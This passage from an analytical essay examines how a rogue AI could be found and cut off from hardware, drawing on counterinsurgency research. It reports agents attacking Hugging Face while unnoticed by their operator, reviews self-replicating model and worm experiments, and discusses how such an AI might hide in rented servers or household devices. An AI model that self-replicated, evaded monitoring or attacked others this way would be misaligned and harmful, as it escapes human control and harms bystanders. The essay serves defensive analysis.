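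Purchase records could in principle account for every server, but they no longer show who has the hardware once a buyer secretly resells it. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may never appear in financial or supply-chain records. An electricity company could find a cluster much smaller than 75 MW by checking its meters, but 1,000 H100s draw no more power than an ordinary factory, so the company would need some other reason to look.

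Proposals for AI treaties set their limits far below what a satellite can see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), on which Barnett bases the regime in *The Closing Window*, would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100 equivalents. That is very strict for training, since Barnett estimates that a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators to train. But 16 H100s make up two servers, enough to run two copies of Kimi K2.6. Even perfect enforcement would allow any number of two-server clusters. Barnett notes more generally that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even small clusters, and therefore puts a lot of weight on not training one.

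Most of these methods also rely on signs of construction, such as cleared land, transformer orders and permit applications, which appear months before the chips arrive. A rogue AI that breaks into a running data centre, or rents part of one, builds nothing. The cooling towers look the same as before, and the power draw may rise slightly or not at all.

### What the machines are running

Even a perfect map of the world's chips wouldn't show who was using them. Epoch often can't tell which company uses a data centre, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses compute without something like the identity checks banks run on customers.

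The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best example so far of an operator that controlled the machines but didn't know what they were being used for. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had likely carried it out, and it then moved to contain them. The agents had been running on OpenAI's systems throughout.

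The agents had left plenty of evidence. METR found more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board used by the roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents were being tested on hacking, so an attack on a real company may have looked much like their assigned work.

A power meter would not have helped detect the agents. If each agent needed as much hardware as a session of Kimi K2.6, 1,200 of them would have used between 7 and 300 of Nvidia's newer chips, depending on how much text each kept in context. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The agents' share would have been well under 0.1 per cent, far less than the normal variation in a data centre's load.

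We can't tell from a single incident how long detection usually takes. OpenAI has since had strong reasons to watch its agents more closely, and other companies can learn from the incident. But few operators of stolen or rented hardware would have had as much access to the agents' messages as OpenAI did.

Better monitoring could separate permitted from forbidden work on a chip. Barnett describes systems that would distinguish training from inference, or confirm that a chip runs only approved models. An adversary might find ways around these systems, and governments might not trust them even if no adversary had. As a last resort, Barnett describes switching the chips off and letting inspectors check that they have no power, which would rule out forbidden work but also prevent useful work.

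### The identification problem in civil war

Governments have faced this difficulty with people for much longer. James Fearon and David Laitin start from it in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003). Rebels are usually far weaker than the government they fight, and an insurgency survives because soldiers don't know who or where the rebels are. Soldiers who knew this could capture or kill them fairly easily.

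Fearon and Laitin studied 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They found that wars were more likely in countries that were poor, politically unstable, populous or mountainous. Ethnic and religious diversity didn't make war more likely once they took income into account. In an otherwise typical country, the risk of a civil war starting within ten years was about 6.5 per cent without mountains and 13.2 per cent if half the land was mountainous. A country with $1,000 less income per head had 41 per cent higher odds of war each year.

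"Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War" interprets low income mainly as a sign of a weak state, one with bad roads, few police and little knowledge of its own villages. Some economists interpret it as a sign that rebels can recruit easily, since poor people give up less when they join. The correlation between low income and civil war could therefore mean that the government lacks information or that the rebels have plenty of manpower. The effect of mountains is easier to interpret, because they hide fighters but don't obviously make anyone more willing to fight.

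Stathis Kalyvas, who named the identification problem, argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that armed groups depend on civilians to tell them who is working for the other side, and that civilians inform only when they expect to survive doing so. He divides territory into five zones, from full government control to full rebel control. Where one side has complete control, few people dare to work for its enemy, so there is little to report. Where the two sides are evenly matched, people stay silent because either side could punish them. Most denunciations should therefore occur where one side is clearly stronger but the other can still operate.

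Since killings of specific people depend on denunciations, they should follow the same pattern. Kalyvas tested this prediction with court records and interviews from the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, for 1943 and 1944. The evidence largely supported it, with little selective violence in the most contested villages. It also showed that many people denounced neighbours over land, marriages or old quarrels, and that armed men who couldn't check the accusations killed the wrong people.

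Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter turned the civilian's choice into a model in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011). In simplified form, a community shares information with the government if

g + v > n,

where g is the value of the services it gets from the government, v is the harm it suffers from rebel violence and n is how much it would rather have the rebels in charge. Take a village with n = 10 and v = 4. It stays silent if services are worth 3 and informs if they are worth 7. Rebels who expect this have a reason to limit their violence, because each attack that hurts civilians brings the village closer to informing.

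The three researchers tested the model in Iraq by comparing attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces with spending on small reconstruction projects in the same districts. More spending predicted less violence only from the summer of 2007, after American commanders had sent more troops to live among the population. Services may do little to reduce violence until civilians also feel safe enough to talk. Commanders put more money where they expected trouble, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

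That study has no direct data on informing. Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro later obtained declassified counts of the tips that Iraqis gave to Coalition forces. Tips fell after Coalition forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did, as the model predicts. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann also found that insurgent violence fell where mobile phone coverage expanded in Iraq. Phones also help insurgents coordinate, but they let a villager report a bomb without being seen near a soldier.

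### Who informs on a machine

Villagers often know who the insurgents are and have to decide whether to report them. A cloud company would usually have less to fear from reporting a rogue AI, but it may not know that it has one as a customer.

The Iraqi model still helps explain the company's incentives. For a company that rents out servers, n is the income from the customer. Eight H100s at $2 an hour each bring in about $140,000 a year. A rogue AI that pays its bills and attacks only strangers does the company no direct harm, so v is close to zero. The company then has a financial reason to report the AI only if g is large enough, for example because the law punishes silence or rewards a report. A company whose machines have been hijacked earns nothing from the intruder and pays for the electricity the intruder uses, so it would want to report the AI as soon as it noticed. Renting may be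 the better way for a rogue AI to avoid informers, even though it leaves a billing record.

When copies of a rogue AI are rare among a cloud company's customers, even a good test will flag mostly honest ones. Suppose 10 of the company's 100,000 customers are rogue copies. A test that catches nine out of ten copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other customers will flag 9 copies and about 1,000 honest customers. If each customer rents eight H100s, closing all the flagged accounts would lose the company about $140 million a year in revenue from honest customers. The company needs a second, more careful check before it closes accounts, and that check also costs money.

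An army that arrested 1,000 innocent villagers to catch 9 insurgents would probably create more insurgents than it caught. Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence often fails because people who suffer whether or not they help the rebels may as well get the rebels' protection. A customer whose account is closed by mistake complains or moves to another provider, but this doesn't create another rogue AI. People searching for a rogue AI can therefore tolerate many more mistakes than a counterinsurgent can, as long as they don't shut down servers that run critical services, such as a hospital's.

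Banks already act as informants, because American law requires them to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits when they do. This gives them more reason to report a customer than a cloud company has. A bank might notice a new firm with no employees that spends nearly all its income on servers. It would notice much less if the AI paid in cryptocurrency, as models did in UK AISI's tests.

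Network operators can see how much data a machine sends but usually can't read it, because most traffic is encrypted. A server that runs 500 sessions at 35 tokens a second each produces about 70 kilobytes of text a second, less than a video call. Agents that browse the web or move files produce more, but so do most businesses. Copying the model to a new machine is easier to notice, because the compressed weights of Kimi K2.6 are 500 GB, about as much data as the server's text output over 80 days. A network operator would therefore have the best chance of detecting the population while it is spreading. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data patterns of training runs spread over many sites, but expects that competent adversaries might evade detection.

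The victims of an attack have the clearest motive to report it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own agents. But a victim sees only the attack, so someone else has to identify the machine behind it. An AI company that traces an attack to its own system must then report its own failure, unlike a villager who denounces a stranger.

A good informant is far more useful for finding hardware than for finding people, because hardware is more concentrated. A villager can identify a few neighbours, while Google could in principle check a quarter of the world's AI compute. Outside the large companies, the nearest equivalent to Fearon and Laitin's mountains is a country that refuses inspections, or a small data centre whose owner asks no questions. Barnett is particularly concerned about smuggled chips, and warns that uncooperative states could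 make this worse by acquiring a lot of hardware. States may also be unwilling to let anyone track the chips in their military data centres. A rogue AI might find it difficult to get into one, but if it did, outsiders would have very little chance of finding it.

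## Running outside data centres

Satellite images and building permits can reveal a data centre, but not a television box in a living room. If a rogue AI could run on household devices like these, there would also be no cloud company to report it. This possibility is the strongest challenge to the idea that a rogue AI's need for hardware makes it easy to find.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year an AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. A botnet is a network of devices that somebody controls without their owners' knowledge.

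On 12 October Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published experiments on what it calls a weight-based replicator, malware that carries a model's weights from device to device. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, lists five steps: the model finds a target, gains the ability to run code on it, sends over the weights and the software that runs them, gets the new copy working, and repeats the process from there. Anthropic tested parts of this cycle separately, and no model small enough for household devices completed all of it.

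### Fifteen television boxes

The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them in a local network. They used the boxes to run Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of which are active for each token. Volný says each box has 1 to 4 GB of memory, while Tom's Hardware says 4 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 13 GB, which is too much for any one box, but splitting them across 15 boxes puts only about 0.9 GB on each.

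Together the 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. GPT-5 needs 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. If Gemma needed as many, the boxes would take 3 to 30 days to do the task.

The local network made the experiment faster than it would have been with boxes in separate homes, which would have to exchange results over the internet. The size of the slowdown depends on how the boxes divide the model. Each token took about 2.6 seconds in the experiment. If each box holds a few consecutive layers and passes its result to the next, a token crosses about 15 connections, and at 20 milliseconds each the internet adds only 0.3 seconds. If the boxes share the work of every layer, with four exchanges per layer, a 30-layer model needs 120 exchanges, which add 2.4 seconds and nearly halve the speed.

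A copy spread over 15 boxes is also fragile, since every box holds a part that the others lack. Suppose each box has a 1 per cent chance of going offline on any day. The chance that all 15 stay online for three days is then 0.99^45, or 64 per cent. If the daily chance of going offline is 5 per cent, that figure falls to 10 per cent. The AI could keep duplicate parts on spare boxes, but each copy would then need more boxes.

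A replicator would also need to run on many kinds of device. Anthropic found that Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, could set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from small hobbyist boards and Apple computers to data-centre accelerators. Volný reports that the success rate at this step rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when the model passed notes from one generation to the next. A population of copies could therefore get better at spreading without any change to its weights.

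### Spreading from box to box

In the spreading test, Anthropic set up eight simulated Android devices on cloud servers, each with a debugging port that required no password. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target device. None of the other open-weight models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The researchers had given those models a way to ask a larger model for help, but they did not use it effectively. Shutting down GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread.

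The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also succeeded. These models would be at least as hard to fit into a TV box as GLM-5.2.

The open ports made the break-in trivial, so Anthropic described the result as an "upper bound on real-world success", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). The setup is more realistic for some cheap TV boxes. Researchers at the security company Synthient documented boxes that left the factory with the same port open, and criminals had already hijacked them.

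Anthropic expects such a replicator to spread slowly, "with a doubling time of days". It estimates that setting up a new copy at the speed of the TV boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours, or 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, for Gemma. A doubling time of five days would be about 130 times as long as the 54 minutes calculated from Palisade's experiment, in which every machine had a data-centre accelerator.

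### Two million boxes, forty accelerators

Past botnets give some idea of how many devices a rogue AI might hijack. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts Kimwolf, a botnet from 2025, at more than 1.8 million Android devices. Tom's Hardware gives more than two million at its peak. Kimwolf spread without a language model, so ordinary malware could already reach these devices. A model that can work out how to break into unfamiliar devices might hijack more.

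Anthropic calculated what a fleet as large as Kimwolf could do. With 15 devices to a copy, it could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together they would produce

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second,

which Anthropic equates to the output of roughly 40 H100s. Volný reports this as a maximum. It takes 50,000 TV boxes to match one H100, and anyone can rent 40 H100s for about $700,000 a year at $2 an hour. To match the 10,000 H100s in METR's scenario, a rogue AI would need 500 million boxes, or 250 Kimwolfs.

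Tom's Hardware also argues that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's time, even at the fastest set-up speed. But the copies would share that work. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, so at five days per doubling the fleet would be complete in 85 days. This assumes, generously, that the AI keeps finding open devices and loses none.

TV boxes are about the worst hardware that could run such a model, and Anthropic points out that a real replicator could use other kinds. A gaming PC is far better. Suppose one does a tenth as much work as an H100. Then 400 infected gaming PCs would match the two million TV boxes, and 100,000 would match METR's 10,000 H100s. The three options compare as follows:

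| Hardware | Machines needed to match 40 H100s | Largest practical model | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV boxes | 2 million | 26 billion parameters, on 15 boxes | Internet provider |
| Gaming PCs | 400 | About 30 billion, on one PC | Owner |
| Servers with eight H100s | 5 | A trillion, on one server | Data-centre operator or landlord |

The owner of a gaming PC would probably notice the fans running all night or a game slowing down. The owner of a TV box would have fewer signs to notice. If two million boxes each drew an extra 5 watts, together they would use an extra 10 MW, more than 150 times as much as 40 H100s with their servers and cooling. But no household would notice the difference in its bill, and no electricity company would see a new load in any one place.

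Powerful home computers are also much rarer than weak ones. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, describes prototype malware that used a language model already installed on the victim's PC, so it had no weights to transfer. It needed some help from its creators and worked only on high-end machines, such as a gaming desktop, and newer PCs with dedicated AI chips. Most computers had neither a model nor a chip able to run one. More machines will be able to run such malware as people replace old PCs.

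### A worm that borrows its reasoning

A rogue AI doesn't have to run a model on every device it infects. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) in which weak machines send their queries to stronger ones that run the model. They withheld many technical details so that others could not easily rebuild the worm.

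The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each machine had at least one known kind of weakness. In each of 15 trials, they released the worm on one additional machine and let it run for seven days without human help. It reached 20.4 of the 33 machines on average, and its copies made further copies for up to seven generations.

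Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. In the worm's design, an infected machine with a GPU installs the language model and then answers questions for infected machines that have none. If one of the GPU machines fails, the others take over its requests. Guan and colleagues conclude that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm.

That conclusion is too strong if the subset includes every machine that can run the model. If the five GPU machines were as easy to infect as the rest, the worm would have reached about three of them. Disconnecting all five would stop the reasoning inside the network, although about 17 other infected machines would remain. The company presumably knows where its own GPUs are, so it could disconnect all five for a day without working out which were infected, whereas an army can't detain everyone in a district who might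 be a guerrilla officer.

The weak machines could still use GPUs elsewhere. Guan and colleagues' scenario begins with the worm already running its model on infected machines outside the company, so the company would also have to block traffic to those machines. If it missed one with a GPU, the worm could keep running, though more slowly as more copies shared that machine.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about GPUs than its design suggests. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for all their tests, so in the main runs the worm's reasoning ran on a shared pool of them, regardless of which machines it had infected. They separately tested installing a model on real GPU machines, which worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that a real worm might have spread more slowly, because it could have to wait for its few GPUs to become free.

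Even with the shared pool, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, by about three a day, rather than exponentially. This may be partly because extra copies brought no extra chips. Each target took hundreds of requests to the model, and only 44 per cent of break-in attempts succeeded.

TV boxes would be slower still. If an attempt takes 300 requests and each produces 500 tokens, 15 boxes running Gemma would need about four and a half days per attempt and, at the same 44 per cent success rate, an average of ten days per success. Setting up the new copy would take another three to six days. A doubling time of days is therefore realistic only where devices are as open as those in Anthropic's test.

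The network had no antivirus software or active monitoring, and every machine could reach every other. But the researchers did not try to hide the worm, and a hostile version would presumably try to avoid detection.

### What the critics say

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He called Anthropic's study an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Engadget's Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, presents the threat as less novel than it seems. Botnets of cheap devices are old, and conventional malware can infect a device within seconds, while Anthropic's replicator would take days.

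Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, although he acknowledged that the tests took place under controlled conditions. He was concerned about a worm that could improvise ways into new devices and run without any central service. Their views are compatible, because Martin's remark is about what Anthropic demonstrated, and the measured speeds support it, while Li is concerned with what a better model could do with the same method.

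Jamieson O'Reilly, the security expert who commented on Palisade's experiment in May, objects in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every hacked machine would be so noticeable that somebody would almost certainly catch the AI. He had in mind models much larger than Gemma. Each of 15 TV boxes sharing Gemma needs to receive only about 0.9 GB, less than it would download to show a high-definition film. Anthropic adds that a hijacked device could fetch the weights from a public website, so no infected machine would have to send them.

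Tom's Hardware also expects the messages between boxes to give the replicator away. That depends on how the boxes divide the model. If each holds consecutive layers, it passes on a few kilobytes per token, which at 0.39 tokens a second is less data than an internet phone call uses. If the boxes share the work of every layer, they exchange far more. Volný reports that Anthropic also lists transfers of several gigabytes among the warning signs, but few households watch their network traffic. O'Reilly's objection is weaker for smaller models, and weaker in homes than in well-run companies.

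Anthropic's forecast is harder to assess. The company projects that models with about 30 billion parameters will be capable of the whole cycle by the end of 2026 if their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index keep rising at the past rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expects small weight-based replicators to follow soon afterwards.

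Other figures allow a rough check of Anthropic's date. Models that fit on a gaming card have trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.2 trailed by about four, so a small model should match GLM-5.2 two to eight months after its release. GLM-5.2 was available by October 2026, which points to June 2027 at the latest. Anthropic's date is therefore plausible but on the early side, and a model that matched GLM-5.2 could enter only unsecured devices.

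Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the study as more of a hypothetical than a prediction. Nobody seems to have found an AI that copies its own weights between real household devices. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes the nearest recent case, an agent built to hijack other people's exposed AI services. The agent did not carry any weights.

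### Why guerrillas can gather and TV boxes can't

Guerrillas have had to choose between hiding and fighting in strength. Mao Zedong's *On Guerrilla Warfare* (1937) advises them to disperse when the enemy surrounds them and to concentrate when they can destroy an enemy unit. If Malaya's 7,000 guerrillas had split into 700 bands of ten, a police post with 30 defenders would have been safe from any one band. But ten bands could have met for a night, outnumbered the post by more than three to one, and scattered again by morning.

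It is dangerous for guerrillas to gather in large numbers, and an army that keeps them on the run can prevent it for years. The Malayan guerrillas broke up into smaller groups as the war went on, and they carried out fewer large attacks. Each fighter remained as capable as before, and the guerrillas lost only the ability to bring many fighters to one place.

A rogue AI on TV boxes would lose much more, because the size of the hardware limits the model it can run. It could link more boxes to hold a larger model, but this would add memory without making it faster. When the boxes hold consecutive layers, each token passes through them one after another, so a single task uses only one box at a time. At 4 bits, Kimi K2.6 would need at least 125 boxes with 4 GB each. It reads about eight times as much data per token as Gemma, so it would take about 20 seconds per token, excluding network delays.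 The hour-long software task would then take between 24 days and eight months.

A rogue AI therefore can't combine two million boxes for one night to do the work of a fast, highly capable model. It can only run many slow copies on them, which would struggle to coordinate. At 0.39 tokens a second, a 500-token message takes 21 minutes to write. An instruction of that length that passes through four copies, each writing its own version, takes nearly an hour and a half to arrive.

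Slowness matters less for work that divides into many independent pieces, such as writing fraudulent emails. The whole fleet would produce about 4.5 billion tokens a day. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per human working day, that would equal the output of 560 to 5,600 people if Gemma's tokens were as useful as GPT-5's. Gemma's tokens are less useful, but the total is still larger than many criminal gangs could manage. For the simplest attacks, a botnet can also concentrate its strength better than any guerrilla force. For example, two million devices can flood one website with traffic at the same moment, though this needs no language model.

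A rogue AI could avoid part of the trade-off by combining the two kinds of machine. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which ordinary code handles routine steps and a model decides what to do when something unexpected happens. The code could spread quickly to weak devices, while the model ran on a few gaming PCs or servers. This AI would be faster and more capable than one that ran on TV boxes alone. It would also depend on far fewer machines, as the Toronto worm depends on its GPU hosts, so finding those machines would matter more than cleaning up every infected device.

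Copies of an AI dispersed across household devices could also survive there while looking for more computing power. Anthropic suggests that a replicator might break into data centres or trick people into giving it credit for computing services, though its experiments demonstrated neither. If the AI succeeded, it could run a much larger model at a useful speed, but a company's staff, bills or monitoring systems might again reveal it. If it stayed on household devices, it might survive for a long time with less computing power than five rented servers.

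## Cutting off hardware and cutting off recruits

A defender who has found a rogue AI still has to cut it off from its hardware. If a copy runs on a rented server and the cloud company cooperates, this can take a minute and harm nobody else. If the machine's owner refuses, the defender may need a police raid or an air strike.

The table lists the main levers. It gives the legal position in the United States, because American companies own most of the chips.

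| Lever | Who must act | How quickly | What it reaches | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Cloud company or model provider | Minutes, once it knows the account | Rented servers and rented models | Standard contracts allow it |
| Identity checks | Cloud company | Before a rental starts | New rentals | Law for banks, apparently only a proposal for cloud companies |
| Export rules | Government | Months to years | New chips sold abroad | In force since 2022 |
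| Location checks on chips | Chip makers | Years, as new chips replace old ones | Smuggled chips | Proposal |
| Disabling malware remotely | Police, with a court order | Weeks or months | Hijacked devices | In use |
| Cutting power or network links | Operator or utility | Minutes to days | Everything in the building | Emergency powers exist, but none seems to mention rogue AI |
| Seizing machines | Police | A day, after an investigation that may take years | Machines at a known address | Ordinary criminal law |
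| Military attack | Armed forces | Hours to days | A building in a hostile country | A use of force under international law |

Losing hardware weakens a rogue AI faster than losing new recruits weakens an insurgency. Fighters who have already joined can keep fighting after recruitment stops, so the insurgency shrinks only as it loses existing members. A copy of an AI needs its accelerator to generate every token, so it stops running as soon as the accelerator does.

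### Accounts, customers and hijacked devices

An employee of a cloud company doesn't need a court's permission to suspend a customer who breaks the company's rules. Pausing the server and saving its memory may be better than deleting the server, because the memory could contain access keys and messages that lead to other copies of the AI. The British got similar help in Malaya, where a large amount of their intelligence came from guerrillas who had surrendered, according to RAND's collection of case studies, *Paths to Victory* (2013).

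Closing an AI's account with one cloud company doesn't stop it from opening another with a different company. Identity checks are supposed to prevent this. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it does not seem to have issued a final rule. Even under the proposed rule, an AI with a convincing American identity would have escaped the check.

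Police can also act against malware on household devices. In September 2024 the American Justice Department announced that the FBI had taken control of the servers behind a botnet of more than 200,000 devices. The FBI used the servers to send every infected device a command that disabled the malware. This worked because the criminals controlled the botnet from central servers. If each copy of a rogue AI made its own decisions, the police would have no central servers to seize. They would have to find a weakness in the copies or ask internet providers to block their traffic.

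### Rules for chips

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell advanced accelerators to China. The requirement limits how much hardware can build up in a country that might not cooperate, but it does not stop an AI from renting a server in Virginia.

Barnett proposes that new chips should have to prove where they are in order to work at all. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne describe a simple way to do this in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

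greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key.

A location check would expose a smuggled chip but not a rogue job on a properly registered server. Barnett also wants governments to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large cloud companies. That would leave fewer places for a rogue AI to hide, but it would also put more unrelated customers in the same buildings, making it harder for governments to switch a building off.

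### Power, networks and the people next door

When a data centre loses mains power, batteries keep the servers running until diesel generators start, and the fuel on site often lasts a day or more. A cooperative operator can turn off one server in seconds, so cutting off the whole building makes sense mainly when the operator won't help or can't tell which server to turn off.

Some legal powers to cut off electricity or communications already exist, though legislators wrote them for other emergencies. A Texas law of 2025 requires new electricity customers above 75 MW to accept disconnection when the grid runs short of power. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities in a war or under threat of one. No one has tested whether a rogue AI would count as such a threat.

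The harm to bystanders depends on how precisely the authorities can locate the AI's servers. Suppose a rogue AI runs on 10,000 H100s, as in METR's scenario, spread evenly over 250 conventional data centres of 20 MW each. Each building then holds five of its servers, which together draw about 60 kW. If the authorities can identify the servers, they need to switch off 15 MW in total. If they know only the buildings, they have to switch off 5,000 MW, which is nearly half of New York City's peak demand, and 99.7 per cent of that power serves other customers.

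Those other users may include hospitals and banks. In September 2025 a battery fire in a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public services offline, some of them for weeks. A planned shutdown would do less damage, because a provider with a few hours' notice could move the most important services elsewhere. But the notice might also reach the AI. Armies face the same choice when they surround a town. If they let civilians leave before an assault, guerrillas can leave among them.

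The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026 are the best evidence of what a deliberate attack does to data centres. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. Banks and payment companies in the Gulf were among the customers whose services failed.

Amazon divides its sites in the Emirates into three zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can survive the loss of one. The strikes disrupted two at once, so ordinary precautions against accidents may not be enough. They also showed that a drone costing tens of thousands of dollars can put a very expensive building out of action. But Amazon's data centres elsewhere kept running, and the company advised customers to move their work to them. A rogue AI with an account in the Emirates could have done the same. To destroy it, an attacker would have had to hit every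 site it used before it could move.

### Measures against an AI that has spread worldwide

If a rogue AI were already running in many countries, closing accounts one by one might be too slow. Vermeer looked for global measures that the United States could take quickly and alone. He considered detonating nuclear weapons in space, shutting down the internet and using other AI systems, and found none of them reliable.

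An explosion in space sends out a fast electromagnetic pulse, which creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity:

voltage ≈ field strength × length of the conductor.

At a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor 1 centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can destroy the small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, which would leave about 50 volts. Many data centres are built much like this, and modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off such an explosion.

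The number of warheads is another difficulty. One explosion produces a field above three-quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Most AI chips are in American data centres, so the United States would have to detonate many of them over its own territory. Other nuclear powers might mistake explosions outside the United States for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. The pulse could also wreck power grids that people needed to fight the AI, and the AI might still restore itself from a backup.

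Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but it is hard to do. Vermeer examines three ways:

- **Names.** Computers look up the numerical address of a website in a directory called the domain name system. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all 13 servers stopped, stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day. An AI could also save the numerical addresses it needed and do without the directory.
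- **Routes.** The large networks at the core of the internet tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all of them withdrew this information together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these networks are probably based outside the United States, and an AI might find routes through smaller ones.
- **Cables and exchanges.** More than 1,000 sites connect networks to one another, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would remain.

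All three would contain a rogue AI without removing it, and people would then have to hunt for it without the internet. The effect would also depend on the kind of AI. An agent made of text files would stop when it lost its connection to the model provider. A copy with its own weights on a server with eight H100s could keep running, though it couldn't spread or contact other copies.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are somewhat more promising, but highly speculative. One kind of program could copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI was using and leave it less computing power. Another could search for the AI and delete it. Defenders could run this search program on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would be limited to machines it could break into. But a search program that needed human approval for each step might be too slow, and one that didn't could itself get out of control.

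Vermeer describes the paper as preliminary. He suggests that if the authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region might be better than a nuclear pulse. His pessimism applies mainly to a crisis nobody has prepared for. He argues that governments should agree in advance on how they would work together, because coordinated local action could replace some of the drastic options.

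### Dangerous models on unmonitored clusters

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting the most advanced AI development.

Under Barnett's plan, governments would watch large clusters to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, partly because such a model is hard to get rid of. If a developer deleted the model, nobody else could be sure that every copy was gone. Developers store many copies on different chips during training and save intermediate versions, so they could easily keep one.

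If the weights then leaked, anyone with a small unmonitored cluster could run the model, and Barnett thinks preventing this could become "effectively impossible". If the model could also acquire computing power and copy itself, shutting it down might be extraordinarily difficult. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments that lost track of existing chips could recover, with difficulty.

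This argument is strong if the aim is to stop anyone from ever running the model, but defenders against a rogue AI might settle for less. Confining it to a few hundred small clusters would fail by Barnett's standard but might still prevent serious damage, depending on what a few hundred copies could do. If the model could design a biological weapon, even one copy might be too dangerous.

The argument also assumes that the dangerous model runs on a few accelerators, but some models become dangerous only if they can reason for a very long time on a lot of hardware. Barnett accepts that this kind of reasoning might be possible only on large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring under his plan. However, no government has adopted the plan, and the amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

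### Half a million people in Malaya

Moving people out of a district is the nearest human equivalent to moving hardware out of a data centre. In Malaya the guerrillas got much of their food, money and information from Chinese squatters, who lived at the edge of the jungle on land they weren't allowed to own. Not all of the squatters helped willingly.

Early in the war, the authorities burned villages and punished whole communities, with little success. In April 1950 Lieutenant General Harold Briggs took charge of operations and began a more systematic programme. Between June 1950 and the end of 1951, the government moved about 500,000 squatters into guarded "New Villages" near roads. It also regrouped up to 600,000 estate workers into places it could defend. There were fewer than 8,000 guerrillas, so the government resettled more than 60 squatters for each one.

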